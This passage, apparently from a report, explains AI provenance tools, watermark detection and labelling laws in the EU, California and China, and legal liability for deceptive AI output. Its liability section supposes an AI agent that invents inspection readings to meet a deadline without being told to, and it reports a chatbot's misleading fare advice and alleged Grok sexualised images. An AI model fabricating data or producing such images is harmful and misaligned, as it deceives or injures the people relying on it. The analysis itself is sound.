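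|---|---|---|---|
| Web Proof | A notary helps run the encrypted connection and signs a commitment to the exchange | The notary and the service | 2–5 times normal |
| Secure-hardware proxy | The exchange passes through a protected chip, which vouches for it | The chip, its maker and the service | About normal |
| Secure hardware running the model | A protected chip confirms which program ran | The chip and its maker | 1–1.3 times normal |
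| Repeated execution | Several computers run the program and compare results | An honest majority | One full run per computer |
| Cryptographic proof of the computation | Mathematics confirms each step | The cryptography | 100–10,000 times normal |

Web Proofs suit agents that use a commercial model over the internet, because the AI company doesn't have to change anything. The operator's computer and the notary each hold part of what the encrypted connection needs, so neither can complete the connection alone. Only the operator can read the conversation, and they can later reveal parts of it while hiding others, such as a password or a proprietary prompt.

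### A trading agent and its costs

Grigor and colleagues tested the system with VeriTrade, an agent that trades cryptocurrency. It collects prices from CoinGecko and market sentiment from Polymarket, a betting site. It then asks Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 what to trade and submits the order to an exchange along with the proofs. Since the market data is public, the agent collects it through a secure-hardware proxy. It uses a Web Proof for the model's answer because the request contains secret credentials and may contain private prompts.

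In 20 runs with each method, decisions took an average of 5.8 seconds with a Web Proof for the model's answer and 4.2 seconds with the proxy. The difference hardly matters for an agent that trades occasionally, but it would rule out a customer-service agent that must answer at once.

Proofs add more delay in longer conversations, because each request sends the whole history again. A Claude Haiku call took 1.8 seconds without a proof, 2.5 seconds with a Web Proof on the first message, and 6.6 seconds with one by the 32nd. Grigor and colleagues describe the overhead as typically below three times the normal delay, but by the 32nd message four of the five models they tested had exceeded that. The smallest model took almost eight times as long as usual.

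A cryptographic proof of the model's calculations would remove the need to trust the AI company, but producing one is still far too slow. Proving the calculations of a network with only 61,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) took about 15 seconds, and modern language models have roughly a million times as many parameters.

VeriTrade's operator could still mislead investors by choosing which proofs to publish. They could run the agent a hundred times and publish only the ten most profitable decisions, and every published proof would be valid. The system also cannot stop someone from presenting an old proof as new. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest adding secure timestamps to deal with the second.

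### New tools and substituted models

*Binding Agent ID*, discussed in the section on agent identifiers, uses a cryptographic proof to tie a verified person to an agent's exact code. Zhou (2026) points out in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* that an agent can acquire new tools while its code stays the same. An agent certified to write software could gain a web browser, and its credential would remain valid. Zhou proposes putting a hash of the complete tool list in the certificate, so that adding a tool invalidates the certificate. Checking the basic version takes about a tenth of a millisecond.

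Zhou also proposes catching a substituted model by running the declared model again on the recorded input. Language models don't always repeat themselves exactly, so a checker has to allow some difference and compare many answers. If each check would expose the substitute with probability ε, the substitute passes n checks with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. A checker who dismisses outcomes less likely than α can therefore conclude that

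ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

With α at 5%, 100 successful checks imply that ε is no more than about 3%. A substitute that behaves differently only on rare requests could still escape detection. Zhou compared nine models from seven providers and found that their consistency varied by a factor of 5.8, so the method suits some models much better than others.

### A painted ceiling and a typed number

These techniques would make the invented inspection report harder to produce, but not impossible. If the couple's bank accepted only photographs signed by a secure camera, the company's owner could no longer generate pictures of a dry house and would have to go there. But he could paint over a brown stain on the bedroom ceiling, wait for the paint to dry and take a photograph. The record would correctly show the time, the place, the camera and the absence of any edits, even though the scene was staged and the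 roof still leaked.

Now suppose the bank also wants a proof of execution for the written report. The owner types in 11% moisture for every room without measuring any of them. The proof correctly shows that the stated model received these numbers and wrote the report from them. VET assumes that outside components, such as price feeds, work correctly, so it would also accept false data from them. A meter that signed its own readings would make it harder to invent numbers, although the owner could still get false readings by holding it against a dry plank.

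### The case for keeping better records

Signed records do make the fraud much more work for the owner. His original fraud took a few minutes at a desk, and he could have repeated it for fifty houses in a day. Now each false report requires a trip to the house, some paint and a photograph that places him in the room. The fresh paint is also evidence that he meant to deceive, so he would struggle to blame the AI. A reliable record of origin reduces the number of things people can lie about and makes some of the remaining lies harder to carry out.

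The benefit may be greater for people who tell the truth. Readers could not check the White House's assurance that its photographs of ICE detainees were unaltered, but a signed history from the camera to the published file would have provided evidence. Young and colleagues call a signature on the original the only trustworthy protection against claims that a real image is fake. Such claims are easy to make, and they become more believable as AI pictures improve.

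Proofs of execution could also settle some disputes about blame. If a company blames its model for a made-up figure, the trace can show whether the figure was already in the company's request. This works only if the company discloses the request, so a customer would need to require this in advance.

### How people read a credential

Critics worry that people will take a valid credential as proof that the content is true. Golaszewski and colleagues complain that promotional material and public statements by the standard's supporters have sometimes exaggerated what it does. The worry is reasonable, because many users misread the browser padlock and could easily make the same mistake with a tick beside a photograph.

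Research on warning labels is more encouraging. The Washington Post cites work by Dilrukshi Gamage and Arosha Bandara, who found that labelling content as AI-generated effectively informed people that it was fake. But this finding may not apply to camera credentials, which give viewers a reason to believe a picture rather than doubt it. A viewer can correctly understand that a camera took the picture of the bedroom and still conclude that the ceiling is sound.

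C2PA now assigns security levels to signing certificates. Young and colleagues say it is not yet known how well the public will understand these levels, and they left detailed studies of users to later work. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* argues that provenance works best when people can inspect and challenge it instead of seeing only a badge. A label such as "Taken with a Nikon camera, then cropped" would probably mislead fewer people than a tick, but it would need to be short because few people will open a full editing history while scrolling through their phone.

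Viewers may also come to distrust pictures that have no credentials. They would then be less likely to believe someone who filmed police violence on an old phone than a government press office with a new camera. Bandara fears that people will mistrust every photograph and video until someone authenticates it. Cheaper phones with secure signing would help, but not with footage already recorded.

Some witnesses also have good reasons to avoid leaving a record. Masnick (2026) recounts a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS: a documentary filmmaker films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to send it anonymously to investigative reporters. Her distributors require editing software that supports Content Credentials, and she gave the software her name, email address and country when she installed it. She has not used AI, but the file's record could reveal who she is. Removing the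 record would protect her but leave the reporters with less evidence that the footage is real.

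## Laws that require AI output to be labelled

Camera makers and AI companies adopted Content Credentials voluntarily, and most websites discard them. The European Union, California and China have now made some kind of marking compulsory. Their laws differ in who must mark or label AI output and what happens to a known operator who ignores the rules.

All three laws concern how an item was made, not whether it is true. The Senate Republicans' deepfake of Chuck Schumer was misleading even though it carried an AI mark. A European company that uses an AI likeness of its chief executive to congratulate staff must label the video, even if the chief executive approved every word.

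### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to put a machine-readable mark in the audio, images, video and text their systems generate. Deployers, the Act's term for people and organisations that use AI professionally, must tell viewers when content is a deepfake. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it.

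The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Under guidelines that the European Commission (2026) approved in July, "existing" includes anything that could plausibly exist. Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer does not intend to deceive anyone. Cropping a picture or correcting its colours does not normally create a deepfake, but replacing a face can.

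An invented photograph of a dry roof would probably count, so in Europe the inspection company would have to label it. An "AI" label on the photograph would have ruined the fraud, so the company's owner has a good reason to leave it off. The company would not have to label the written report, because it sends reports privately to customers. The text could still contain the AI provider's hidden mark, but this would only show that AI had helped to write the report, which may also be true of an honest inspector's report.

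Deepfakes that are obviously satirical or artistic need only a discreet disclosure that doesn't spoil the work, but the guidelines require the standard label if a deepfake is both creative and informative. If a European press office altered an arrest photograph as the White House did, it could hardly avoid the label by calling the picture a meme, because it would be using the picture to announce a real arrest. EU institutions that break the rules face fines of up to €750,000, while each member country decides to what extent its own public authorities can be fined.

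### What applies in December 2026

All of Article 50 now applies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it gave labelling only a short delay:

| Duty | Start date |
|---|---|
| Deployers label deepfakes and certain published text | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers mark the output of systems new to the market | 2 August 2026 |
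| Providers mark the output of systems already on the market | 2 December 2026 |

The regulation gave only providers until December, so a deployer who published an unlabelled deepfake in October had no grace period. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, could give the impression that deployers had until December too. Nobody has to label deepfakes made before August, but the labelling duty applies to text that a deployer generated before August and published afterwards.

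The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. An inspection company with a turnover of €400,000 would risk at most €12,000, while 3% of Meta's 2024 revenue is almost $5 billion. The lower limit protects small businesses from ruin, but a fine that small may not deter an owner who is already willing to commit fraud.

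Labelling AI output also does not exempt it from other laws. On 2 December the EU banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and labelling such an image as AI-generated would not make it lawful. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of turnover.

### What the code of practice requires

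The Act gives little detail on how to mark or label AI output. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) supplies it. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but those that don't must find another way to show regulators that they comply with the law.

Providers that sign generally have to use two layers of marking on images, audio and video. The first is signed metadata, such as a Content Credential, and the second is an invisible watermark. Providers must also offer a detection tool, usually free of charge, and forbid users to remove the metadata on purpose. (Makers of open-source systems need only advise against it.)

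Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is at least 200 tokens long. A token is a word or part of a word. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe one way to add such a watermark:

1. Before the model chooses each token, the software uses the preceding token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half.
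2. It makes the green tokens slightly more likely.
3. A detector with the same key later counts the green tokens.

Text without the watermark should contain about half green tokens. If a passage has T tokens and G of them are green, the detector computes

z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

A high z suggests a watermark. If 60% of the tokens are green, z is about 2.8 for 200 tokens and 6.3 for 1,000. Unmarked text would reach 2.8 by chance about once in 430 passages, and 6.3 less than once in a billion. A teacher who used 2.8 as the threshold to check 10,000 human-written, 200-token answers would wrongly suspect about 23 students. This explains why the code lets companies restrict detectors for plain text to regulators, journalists, researchers and other experts.

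Writers have also worried that watermarks make AI prose worse. In August, Uuk (2026) reported in *The Watermarking Era* that experts rejected this complaint and that Anthropic had described how it would mark Claude's text.

Deployers that sign the code must use a label whose main element is the letters "AI", and viewers must be able to see it without clicking. On a video, the label must appear at the start, at regular intervals where possible, and after any advertising break. An audio deepfake must normally open with a short spoken disclaimer. If Steve Kramer's robocall had opened with one, few voters would have believed that Biden was calling.

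By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. ElevenLabs, whose software cloned Biden's voice for Kramer, and xAI, which makes Grok, were not on the list but must still obey Article 50 in Europe.

### A responsible editor instead of a label

A deployer can publish AI text on a matter of public interest without a label if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

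Under the European Commission's guidelines, the exemption applies only if the reviewer knows the subject, examines the substance and at least checks the facts. Running a spellchecker or glancing at the text before approving it isn't enough. If AI makes a substantive change after the review, the exemption no longer applies. The publisher should also post the name and contact details of whoever is responsible where readers can easily find them.

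This is closer to the American rule for lawyers' signatures than to an identity check, because the editor's name comes with a duty to look into what the text says. It is also a sensible way to treat newspapers, because a reader of an article on vaccines gains more from knowing that an editor checked the figures than from knowing that AI drafted the third paragraph.

Deloitte's report for the Australian government would have been a good test of the EU's rules, since welfare penalties are a matter of public interest. A reviewer who checked the facts should have noticed the invented references, so a regulator could have argued that nobody had done the required review and that the text needed a label.

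However, the exemption is hard to police. The code requires a signatory to describe its review process and the staff assigned to it, but not to document the review of each text. A publisher could approve hundreds of articles without reading them and claim to have checked them all. A regulator would probably notice only if a reader complained about a mistake.

The exemption also cannot stop an editor who wants to mislead. Suppose the owner of a supplement company uses AI to write an article about a worthless pill, reads it carefully and publishes it under the company's name. A regulator could argue that approving known falsehoods is not fact-checking. But even if the regulator won, the company would have breached Article 50 by omitting the label, while the false medical claims would fall under consumer law.

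### California's duties for AI companies

California's AI Transparency Act puts its main duties on companies that make AI systems with more than a million monthly users. It covers images, audio and video but not text. The 2025 amendment moved the start date from January to 2 August 2026, the same start date as Article 50 of the EU AI Act.

A covered company must embed a hidden disclosure in what its system creates. The disclosure must state the company's name, the system and its version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. The company must also provide a free detection tool, which may not reveal personal information about the user.

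The company must offer a visible label, but users can decline it. A consultant who clones a politician's voice and declines the label does not break this law, though California has other laws against fraud and impersonation. Of the three regimes, this law is the weakest against a known operator who sets out to deceive.

A company that licenses its system to others must require them by contract to preserve the system's ability to add these disclosures. If it learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. This may work against a business that builds an app on someone else's model, but it is much less useful against someone who takes a screenshot of a finished picture.

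The amendment also extends the law to platforms and device makers. From January 2027, large platforms must detect hidden disclosures that follow widely used standards and show users what they contain, and must not knowingly remove them. From 2028, new cameras and phones sold in the state must let users embed a record of origin in what they capture.

AI companies, platforms and device makers owe $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. If a court counted one violation a day, a company that ignored its duty for a year would owe about $1.8 million. That is a serious sum for a start-up, but Meta projected that its 2024 revenue from ads for scams and banned goods would be thousands of times larger.

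### China's labels and the user who asks for none

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. They require AI services to put visible labels on content that could confuse or mislead the public, including realistic images, cloned voices and machine-written text. Services must also embed in the file's metadata a hidden label that includes the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content.

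People who post AI content must declare it, and platforms must check. If a platform finds a hidden label in the metadata, it tells viewers that the item is AI-generated. If it finds no hidden label but the user declares the item, it tells viewers that the item may be AI-generated. If the user declares nothing but the platform detects other signs of AI, it tells viewers that it suspects the item is AI-generated. These three notices show uncertainty more clearly than a single badge would, though viewers may miss the difference while scrolling.

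Article 9 of the measures lets a user ask for output without the visible label. The provider may supply it if the user agreement states that the user must label the content and is responsible for how they use it. The provider must then keep logs for at least six months, including information about who received the content. The article waives only the visible label, so the hidden one stays in the file. The user must still declare that the content is AI-generated when posting it online.

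Like the EU's exemption for reviewed text, this Chinese provision waives the visible label if a person takes responsibility for the content. But in the EU an editor must review the text, and readers can find out who is responsible for it. In China the user only has to accept an agreement, and the provider keeps the user's details in a log that readers never see. The Chinese provision also covers pictures and voices, which need a label in the EU even if an editor has approved them.

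In the Biden case, logs would have led investigators only to the acquaintance who made the recording for Kramer, but the acquaintance could have named Kramer. Keeping the logs for six months would have been enough, since Kramer's name emerged in seventeen days. Six months could be too short for the couple with the inspection report, who might not discover the leak until the following winter.

The measures set no fines of their own. Internet regulators, the police and other authorities punish violations under existing laws.

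| Question | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who embeds the hidden mark? | The provider | A provider with over a million monthly users | The provider |
| Who must show a visible label? | The professional user, for deepfakes and some text | Nobody, but the provider must offer one | The provider by default, and platforms when they detect AI content |
| Whom does the mark identify? | Nobody, unless the provider adds its own name | The provider | The provider, by name or code |
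| What happens to a known operator who shows no label? | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Nothing under this act | Penalties under other laws |

None of the three requires the mark to name the operator. The European Commission's guidelines say that marking focuses on how content was made, "not on who created the content", and that providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. That would protect the documentary filmmaker who wants to send footage anonymously. It also means a victim who finds the mark on a fake still has to discover who made it.

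### Enforcement so far

China has the longest record with such laws. In February 2026 its internet regulator announced that it had acted against more than 13,000 accounts and removed over 540,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. These totals show that the authorities enforce the rules, but they don't show what share of AI content is still unlabelled. The campaign also targeted false information, so it is unclear how many accounts would have been punished for a missing label alone.

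European regulators have barely started enforcing the labelling rules. National authorities share this work with the Commission's AI Office, which supervises many systems whose developers also make the underlying models. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Poland's AI enforcement office opened on 28 October with powers to inspect and fine companies, and that common European technical standards for marking are still being prepared.

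Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators before the duty applied and found that only 38% had adequate machine-readable marking. Marks help few people if platforms ignore them, as Instagram often did in Indicator's audit. Meta has since signed the code's section for providers, but Article 50 doesn't oblige platforms to read the marks when they only distribute other people's content. The code only encourages platforms to preserve the metadata. California's rule for platforms could therefore help ordinary viewers more than its weak rules for users suggest.

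### What a label does to belief

In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed misleading AI-generated images to 7,579 Americans. Every label they tested reduced belief in the claims that went with the images. However, labelling an image only as AI-generated had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post.

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Altay and Gilardi tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made people rate a headline as less accurate, whether it was true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of a label saying "false". Participants tended to assume that AI had written the whole article without supervision. This supports the EU's exemption for reviewed text, since a label that didn't mention the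 review would make readers distrust an article that an editor had checked.

Labels do not always reduce the influence of AI output. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. Most participants believed the label that named AI as the author, but it did not make the arguments less persuasive. This is reasonable, because an argument can be good whoever wrote it. It is more worrying when the AI output is invented evidence. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing and warned them that it was fake. Many still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning.

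An "AI modified" label on the White House's picture might have only partly helped Levy Armstrong, because some viewers would still have remembered her sobbing. The code encourages deployers to say what they changed, and a label reading "face altered to add tears" would have been much more useful than the letters "AI". In the EU's tests of its icons, people found versions with a word such as "modified" clearer and easier to notice.

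Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU for *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*. Labels made false claims with AI images less credible, as lawmakers hope, but also made true claims with AI images less credible. When some images carried labels, participants also found false claims more credible if they came with unlabelled, human-made images.

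Survey participants rate posts one after another and have nothing at stake, so the effect may be smaller on a real feed. If it does occur there, it will help people who deceive without AI. For example, none of these laws requires an owner who paints over a stained ceiling and photographs it with an ordinary camera to label the picture. People used to seeing labels on fakes may trust the picture a little more because it has none.

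## Who is legally responsible for a deceptive AI output

Labelling laws punish missing labels but rarely compensate anyone. Someone who loses money because of a false AI output usually has to rely on older laws on fraud, negligence and consumer protection. They can pursue the principal, the provider or the channel, which is the website or phone company that carried the output. The law is fairly clear about principals but much less clear about providers.

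### The airline and its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline's chatbot said that bereaved passengers who had already travelled could claim a reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket date, so Moffatt paid full fare both ways and applied within a week. The airline refused because its actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, didn't allow claims after travel.

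In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal understood this as an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there.

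That disposed of the airline's excuse, but Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

1. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care. It did, because it was selling a service to a customer.
2. Its statement was untrue or misleading. An employee had already admitted by email that the chatbot used "misleading words".
3. It made the statement negligently. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, and saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.
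4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
5. The reliance caused a loss, which the tribunal put at C$650.88. Interest and fees brought the award to C$812.02.

Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman's commentary, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in a message to fellow legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it was relying on. A company that could show months of careful testing, or a clear disclaimer, would have a better argument. The basic result still seems right, because the airline chose the chatbot, could correct it and took the money for the tickets.

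### Fraud, carelessness and consumer protection

Negligent misrepresentation is one of several possible claims. Fraud is harder to prove because it depends on what the defendant knew. Consumer-protection claims are often easier to prove. The main US federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) sets out what the FTC must show to prove deception.

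| | Fraud | Negligent misrepresentation | Deception under Section 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement | A false statement of an important fact | An untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement | A statement, omission or practice likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important |
| The defendant's state of mind | Knew it was false or didn't care, and meant the victim to rely on it | Owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care | No intent required |
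| Reliance | The victim justifiably relied on it | The victim reasonably relied on it | No need to show that it fooled anyone |
| Loss | Required | Required | Not required |
| Who brings the case | The victim | The victim | The FTC |

Most American states have their own consumer-protection laws, and many of these let victims sue.

The inspection company's owner, who ordered an AI agent to invent moisture readings, committed fraud, just as he would have if he had ordered an employee to do it.

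Now suppose an inspector really visits the house and measures 31% moisture in the bedroom. The agent writes 13% in the report, and the owner sends it without checking it against the inspector's notes. That is probably negligent misrepresentation. It would be fraud only if the owner suspected the figures were wrong and didn't care.

The hardest case is an agent that deceives without being told to. The owner tells it to finish every report by Friday, the inspector has missed one house, and the agent makes up plausible readings for it. A fraud claim may well fail because no person at the company knew the readings were false. If a human employee had made them up on the job, the company would usually be liable for the employee's fraud even if the owner didn't know about it. The couple can still sue for negligence, but they may recover less, because a contract that limits the company's liability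 to the inspection fee may hold up against a negligence claim but usually not against a fraud claim.

### Agency law when the agent is software

Courts have long applied agency law to people who act for others, such as employees, brokers and lawyers. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) examines how much of that law is useful for AI. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard American summary of agency law, stated in 2006 that a computer program cannot legally be an agent and that programs are, "at present", "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt therefore draws ideas from agency law but does not argue that courts should apply it directly to AI.

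Under the Restatement, a principal is liable for an agent's wrongful act if the principal authorised it or later ratified it (accepted it as their own). Principals are also liable for harm caused by their own negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. Similar rules for AI would cover much of the Friday deadline case. An owner who sends out reports without checking them has supervised the agent badly. If he later learns that the readings are invented and keeps the fee, a court could find that he ratified them.

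Liability for negligence covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits systems whose behaviour is so hard to predict. The limit would not help the owner much in this case. Courts have dealt with thousands of filings that contained material invented by AI, so a business can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen a model making something up. The limit would matter more if an agent did something highly unusual.

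Another difficulty is that, in agency law, a principal who has less control over an agent is less likely to be liable for the agent's wrongs. Kolt quotes Matthew Oliver, a legal scholar, who warns that operators could then avoid liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate". Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Kolt also cites, argue that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not lower anyone's duty of care. Their rule would close the gap in the Friday case, since the couple would be no worse off than if a human agent had invented the readings.

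Agency law also relies on punishing the agent, who can lose a job, a licence or a good reputation. Software does not value any of these by default. A developer could train an agent to value its own money, but Kolt points out that this would give it a reason to put its interests ahead of its principal's. Human supervisors cannot keep up with agents that work very fast, and AI supervisors may make the same kinds of mistakes as the agents they supervise. For now, the law has to put pressure on the people and companies behind the agent.

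### Rytr and the 83,000 reviews

In September 2024 the FTC tried to hold a provider responsible for text that its customers might use to deceive people. Rytr sold an AI writing service with 43 settings for different kinds of text, including emails, story plots and, until recently, "Testimonial & Review". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, a user chose a tone and typed a few words, and the tool added details of its own. One user entered "this roofing company near me" and "called them for roof inspection", and the tool produced a glowing review by a supposed roofer who had used the company for over two years.

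Twenty-four customers each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services, and another generated more than 39,200 in one month for "replica" designer handbags and watches.

The FTC accused Rytr of giving others the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. It also alleged an unfair practice, arguing that the tool was likely to harm consumers and had little or no legitimate use. In a settlement, Rytr agreed to stop offering review-writing services under an order that would last 20 years. Three commissioners supported the case and two dissented.

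Ferguson, one of the dissenters, traced the FTC's theory to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that falsely labelled its goods as wool. Retailers knew the labels were false but shoppers didn't, and the Court held the company responsible. Ferguson thought Rytr was different because a customer could edit one of its drafts into an honest review. He argued that under the FTC's theory, the makers of pencils, printers and billboards would be breaking the law too. He would hold the provider of such a tool liable only if the provider knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use the tool to deceive. The other dissenter, Melissa Holyoak, stressed in the Federal Register (2024) that the FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted a draft.

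The FTC (2024) told critics that the case was narrow and did not condemn every company that offers to write reviews. Consumer Reports (2024), which supported the order, argued that fake reviews persist because violators, including platforms that facilitate the abuse, face too few consequences.

Ferguson later became the FTC's chairman. On 22 December 2025 the FTC cancelled the order, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cites the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which told the agency to review past orders that unduly burden AI innovation. The FTC also concluded that the complaint did not describe a violation. It reasoned that Rytr had not written deceptive marketing material itself, that its tool was not inherently deceptive, and that the complaint did not allege that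 Rytr knew or should have known that customers were using the reviews illegally.

Ferguson's test is good, but Rytr might have failed it if the FTC had investigated further. It is hard to think of an honest reason for a customer to generate 83,000 reviews of moving companies. Another customer signed up with a business email address and generated thousands of reviews for a business of the same name. All this was in Rytr's own records. The complaint did not include a published fake review, but investigators could have looked for one by searching review sites for the tool's sentences.

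The business email address also shows how an identity check can affect a provider's liability. Thousands of reviews from an anonymous account might be an experiment, but they look much more suspicious when the account belongs to the business under review. A provider that verifies its customers therefore has more reason to know what they are doing. If liability depends on that knowledge, some providers may prefer to avoid it.

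Both sides agreed that a person who posts a fake review is responsible for it. According to Truth in Advertising's *The Growing AI Conundrum*, all five FTC commissioners had voted in August 2024 for a rule that prohibits fake reviews, including those written by AI.

### The Grok lawsuits

Elon Musk's xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, lets its chatbot Grok reply to posts on X. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a South Carolina woman who posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on 2 January 2026. The next day she found that Grok had altered it to show her in a revealing bikini and posted the result publicly. She is now the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action in California. According to ABA Journal, her complaint alleges that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and that between 41% and 65% of them,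 or at least 1.8 million, were sexualised.

These pictures can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows they are fake, so these cases are only partly about deception. The cases are still the most important current test of whether a provider is legally responsible for what users ask its AI to make.

Some plaintiffs treat Grok as a badly designed product. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in New York in January, claiming among other things that Grok was defective. Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reported her allegation that xAI did not remove the sexual images despite her public and private requests. The California plaintiffs' complaint, amended in May, alleges that Grok failed to meet industry standards, according to MLex's *X.AI faces amended US claims over Grok deepfakes* (2026). A separate class action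 over sexual images of children also names Stability AI, another maker of image generators, as Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reported in July.

On 23 November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies. They argue that the companies harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when designing Grok, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) describes a further allegation that one of Grok's modes was meant to produce sexualised images.

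xAI has meanwhile gone after a user. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reported in July that the company had sued a South Carolina man who allegedly used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. If the allegation is true, he plainly deserves to be held responsible. His guilt would not settle whether xAI should have built a system that refused him.

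The comparison with pencils is much weaker for Grok than for Rytr, because Grok allegedly published its pictures on X within a day, while nobody had shown that a Rytr review reached the public. St. Clair also says she told the company what was happening. If she did, the company knew about the harm, which the FTC could not show in Rytr's case.

No court has yet had to choose between these arguments in the California class action. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that xAI has asked a judge to pause the case and wants it moved to Texas, while four plaintiffs are fighting to keep it in California. The cases in both states have only just begun.

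### When the channel also made the picture

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act makes it hard to sue platforms over other people's scam advertisements. It would also give X strong protection if someone made a fake picture elsewhere and uploaded it. Phone companies operate under different rules, as Lingo's settlement over the Biden robocall showed.

Section 230 is harder to apply to Grok because Grok made the pictures. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) reported in March that a suit by three Tennessee teenagers could test how far Section 230 extends. xAI could argue that the user provided the photograph and the idea, and that Grok only carried out the request. The teenagers could answer that no abusive image existed until Grok made one. Their argument seems stronger, since the harmful part of the picture came from xAI's model. A court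 that agreed could leave X immune for a fake that a user uploaded but hold xAI, its owner, liable for an identical one made by Grok.

### Whom the law should make pay

One view is that whoever directs a deceptive output is responsible for it. A person who orders a lie knows it is a lie, while the toolmaker usually doesn't, and honest customers shouldn't have to accept a worse tool because of someone else's fraud. This is close to Ferguson's position, and it works well only when the principal is solvent and easy to find. It also gives no clear answer when an AI agent invents something on its own, because nobody directed the lie.

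Economists often prefer to put the loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. Kolt proposes a related test based on each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. A company that has seen an agent's safety tests and can change the agent's design would bear more responsibility than a customer who can do neither.

Who should be responsible depends on the kind of deception. The problem is obvious from a request to undress a woman in a photograph, and a single safeguard at the provider could protect millions of people. An inspection company's request to write up a list of moisture readings looks the same whether or not anyone took them. The company's owner can prevent that kind of fraud at no cost by telling the truth. If providers had to pay for every false report, they would probably raise prices for honest inspectors or refuse to serve them, while a dishonest owner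 could download a model and run it himself.

Kolt cites Miriam Buiten, who argues that developers and users should share liability because neither fully controls an autonomous system. That seems fair in the Friday deadline case, in which the model invented the readings and the owner failed to check them. But somebody has to decide what happens when one of them cannot pay. Suppose a new roof costs $30,000 and a court finds the owner 90% at fault and the provider 10%. If each pays only its share and the owner is bankrupt, the couple get $3,000. If either can be made to pay the whole amount, the couple can recover all $30,000 from the provider, even though it was only 10% at fault.

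Kolt also warns that strict standards could leave specialised AI systems to smaller companies with less money for safety. Agency law expects more of an agent with special skills, so an AI system built for home inspections might have to meet a higher standard than a general chatbot. Large developers could respond by avoiding specialised systems.

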